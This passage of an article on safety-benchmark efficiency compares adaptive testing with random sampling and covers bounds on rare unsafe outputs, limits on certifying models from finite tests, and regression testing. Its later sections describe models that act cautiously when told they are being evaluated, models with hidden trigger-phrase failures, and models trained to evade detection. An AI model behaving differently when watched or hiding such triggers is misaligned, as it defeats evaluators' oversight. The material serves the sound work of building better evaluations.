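| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (risky requests) | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (hostile dialogues) | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
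| SimpleSafetyTests (harmful requests) | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench (multiple choice) | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The adaptive test's saving on AIR-Bench is 99.9%, but random selection matches it at around 50 items, which is still under 1% of the benchmark. On HarmBench, random selection does as well from the start. On SafetyBench, random selection reaches 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test is still below that at 3,000. One likely reason is that the researchers had only 19 models from which to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 items.

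A correlation of 0.90 is also a loose standard. If we rank ten models and swap first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.94. The savings may be small too. Running 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP cost about $100, so short tests are mainly useful when people grade the answers or each run is expensive.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and tried to recover the scores themselves from a subset of items. On three of the benchmarks, the error was 18% to 34% lower with ten adaptively chosen items than with ten random ones. With 50 items, random choice matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight. Fixed 25-item tests recovered combined scores for groups of benchmarks with typical errors of 4 to 7 percentage points, compared with 5 to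 7 for random items. Errors of that size are acceptable for comparing models that often fail, but they are too large to show whether a failure rate is 1% or 0.1%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues improved their results more by changing how they combined the benchmark scores than by using any of their selection algorithms. Seven of the benchmarks reward refusals or truthful answers, but OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more do better on some of the tests and worse on this one, so the scores partly cancel out in a plain average. After the OR-Bench-Hard score was reversed, 25 random items ranked the models with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.65. However, the reversed average measures how strict a model is, and a model can raise it by refusing harmless requests.

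Both studies also remove items on which all the earlier models got the same result. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking* does this only for its fixed lists, by setting a minimum variance that a single disagreement among so few models exceeds. Like ProEval's score estimate, a short test can then miss a weakness that no earlier model had, which is often what a safety evaluator most wants to find.

Two models with equal ability estimates can fail on different items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that 40-item tests could not distinguish on any benchmark. The two models in a typical pair still had different results on 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 items.

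### One prompt, many answers

A model may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply on the tenth. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which is meant to make answers repeatable. The same model's results still typically changed between collections on 2.8% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another, where small differences in wording could change the grade.

The evaluator therefore has to split the budget between new prompts and repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose 1% of prompts are risky, and each risky prompt produces an unsafe answer 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. With 3,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure depends on the split:

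| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 300 | 10 | 86% |
| 30 | 100 | 26% |

New prompts are better than repeats for finding a first failure and for estimating the average, as long as the pool is large and a repeat uses as much of the budget as a new prompt. The evaluator needs repeats to learn how risky a particular prompt is. One safe answer is weak evidence that the risk is low, and users can ask again. If a prompt has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer, 100 attempts will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

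*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk by T, the number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one. If answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T averages 1/p. T also makes sense when answers depend on one another, as when an attacker keeps rewording a request.

The difficulty is that the evaluator usually stops before seeing an unsafe answer. If p is one in a million, ten answers will almost certainly all be safe, and the evaluator learns only that T is above 10. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive. Davidov and colleagues adapt a method from that field to predict a lower bound L(x) for each prompt, such that T is at least L(x) for, say, 90% of new prompts:

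1. Train a model to predict low quantiles of T from the prompt's text.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and set a maximum number of answers for each one before sampling.
3. Sample answers until the first unsafe one or the maximum.
4. Estimate how often T falls below the predicted bound, and choose the highest quantile at which this happens for at most 10% of prompts.

The maximum may depend on the prompt but not on its answers. With an average budget of 20 answers per prompt, the evaluator could give each prompt a one-in-five chance of getting up to 100 answers and skip the prompts that aren't chosen. When checking a bound of 100, each early failure then gets an inverse-probability weight of five. Large weights add noise, so Davidov and colleagues cap the weights and make their average as small as the budget allows.

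Their theorem holds for any language model, however accurate the predictions in step 1 are, but it can be very loose. With 1,000 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 5 and 95% confidence, it guarantees that the bound holds for 49% of new prompts instead of 90%. Reducing the shortfall to five percentage points would take about 66,000 calibration prompts. Still, in experiments with Llama 3.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead models to produce toxic language, the method gave more informative bounds and more reliable risk estimates than simpler versions did.

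For rare failures, the main weakness is that the 90% guarantee is an average over prompts. If 5% of prompts are dangerous, the method could give every one of them a bound that is far too high and still meet its guarantee. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts, but attackers' prompts need not.

### What safe answers nearby can't show

Suppose a model behaves safely unless a request contains one unusual phrase. Adding the phrase barely changes a prompt's embedding, so the kernel assigns a correlation of 0.99 between the severity scores with and without it. The scores have a prior standard deviation of 0.2. After the evaluator runs the prompt without the phrase and gets a safe answer, the standard deviation for the prompt with the phrase falls to 0.028 (ignoring noise). An unsafe score of 1 is then about 35 standard deviations from the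 prediction. The Gaussian process assigns this failure almost no probability, though nobody has run the prompt that triggers it.

The low variance comes from assuming that the two prompts behave alike, so it is not evidence that the second one is safe. The assumption also makes the evaluator less likely to find the failure. Variance-based criteria assign little value to running the second prompt, and ProEval's failure search excludes it because its predicted severity is so low.

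A better selection rule can't solve this problem in general. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that without assumptions linking tested and untested prompts, no method can reliably count a model's failures from a limited number of runs. They represent a model as a function that passes or fails each of 2^n possible inputs, and require only that a small logical circuit can compute it. The evaluator may choose each input after seeing the earlier results. The proof runs as follows:

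1. Number the inputs in order and toss a coin. If it lands heads, the model passes everything. If tails, it fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position.
2. If the number of runs times the block's length is at most a quarter of all inputs, the evaluator misses the block at least three-quarters of the time.
3. The evaluator then sees only passes, exactly as with the perfect model. The true number of failures is either 0 or 2M + 1, and any single estimate is off by more than M in one of the two cases.
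4. The evaluator is therefore wrong by more than M at least 3/8 of the time.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. By this argument, an evaluator with 137,000 runs can't reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on two million of them.

In this proof the failures form one unbroken block, so nearly every failing input has failing neighbours. Knowing that neighbours usually behave alike doesn't help until a run lands inside the block, because the scores just outside it are perfect.

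Random sampling still works for estimating average scores, despite the theorem. Two million failures out of 1.1 trillion is a rate of about 1 in 550,000, and 137,000 random passes correctly show that the rate is probably below 1 in 46,000. That is good enough for many purposes, but not if an attacker can search for the failing block instead of drawing inputs at random.

Strong assumptions about the model can make certification possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output 1 when the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd. Any such function that isn't zero everywhere equals 1 on exactly half of the inputs. If a model's failures are known to follow such a function, a model that fails at all has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten random tests. Wu and colleagues offer no comparable assumption for language models, and they expect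 (but don't prove) that their negative result extends to transformers.

### Selection for regression tests

Selected prompts can still be used for regression testing, where a developer checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The developer already has the previous version's scores on the full pool, and the new version is usually very similar to it. The selection can include every prompt with a known failure and those on which recent versions disagreed. It doesn't have to represent all possible requests, because it is meant to detect changes in known behaviour.

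Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend short tests for comparing training checkpoints and for checking the effects of fine-tuning, new system prompts or quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). Their results suggest that these tests can detect large changes. In one experiment, a system prompt told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The researchers compared each model's ability on 40 items with its earlier estimate, and this flagged 84% of the runs. In a separate check, one model served through an API gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months, while the researchers expected about 2% from ordinary variation.

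If a model is cautious only on certain topics, or only when a trigger phrase appears, its overall ability estimate barely changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detect these cases by looking for improbable patterns of results, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of normal models, this method caught 90% of the topic-specific runs and 97% of the triggered ones. But they produced the behaviour with simple instructions, and a model trained to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

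A regression list can still miss a new failure in a part of the pool it doesn't cover. Developers can reduce this risk by adding fresh random prompts to the test for each update. If ten successive versions each pass 300 new random prompts, for 3,000 passes in total, developers can be 95% confident that the average failure rate across the ten versions is below 1 in 1,000.
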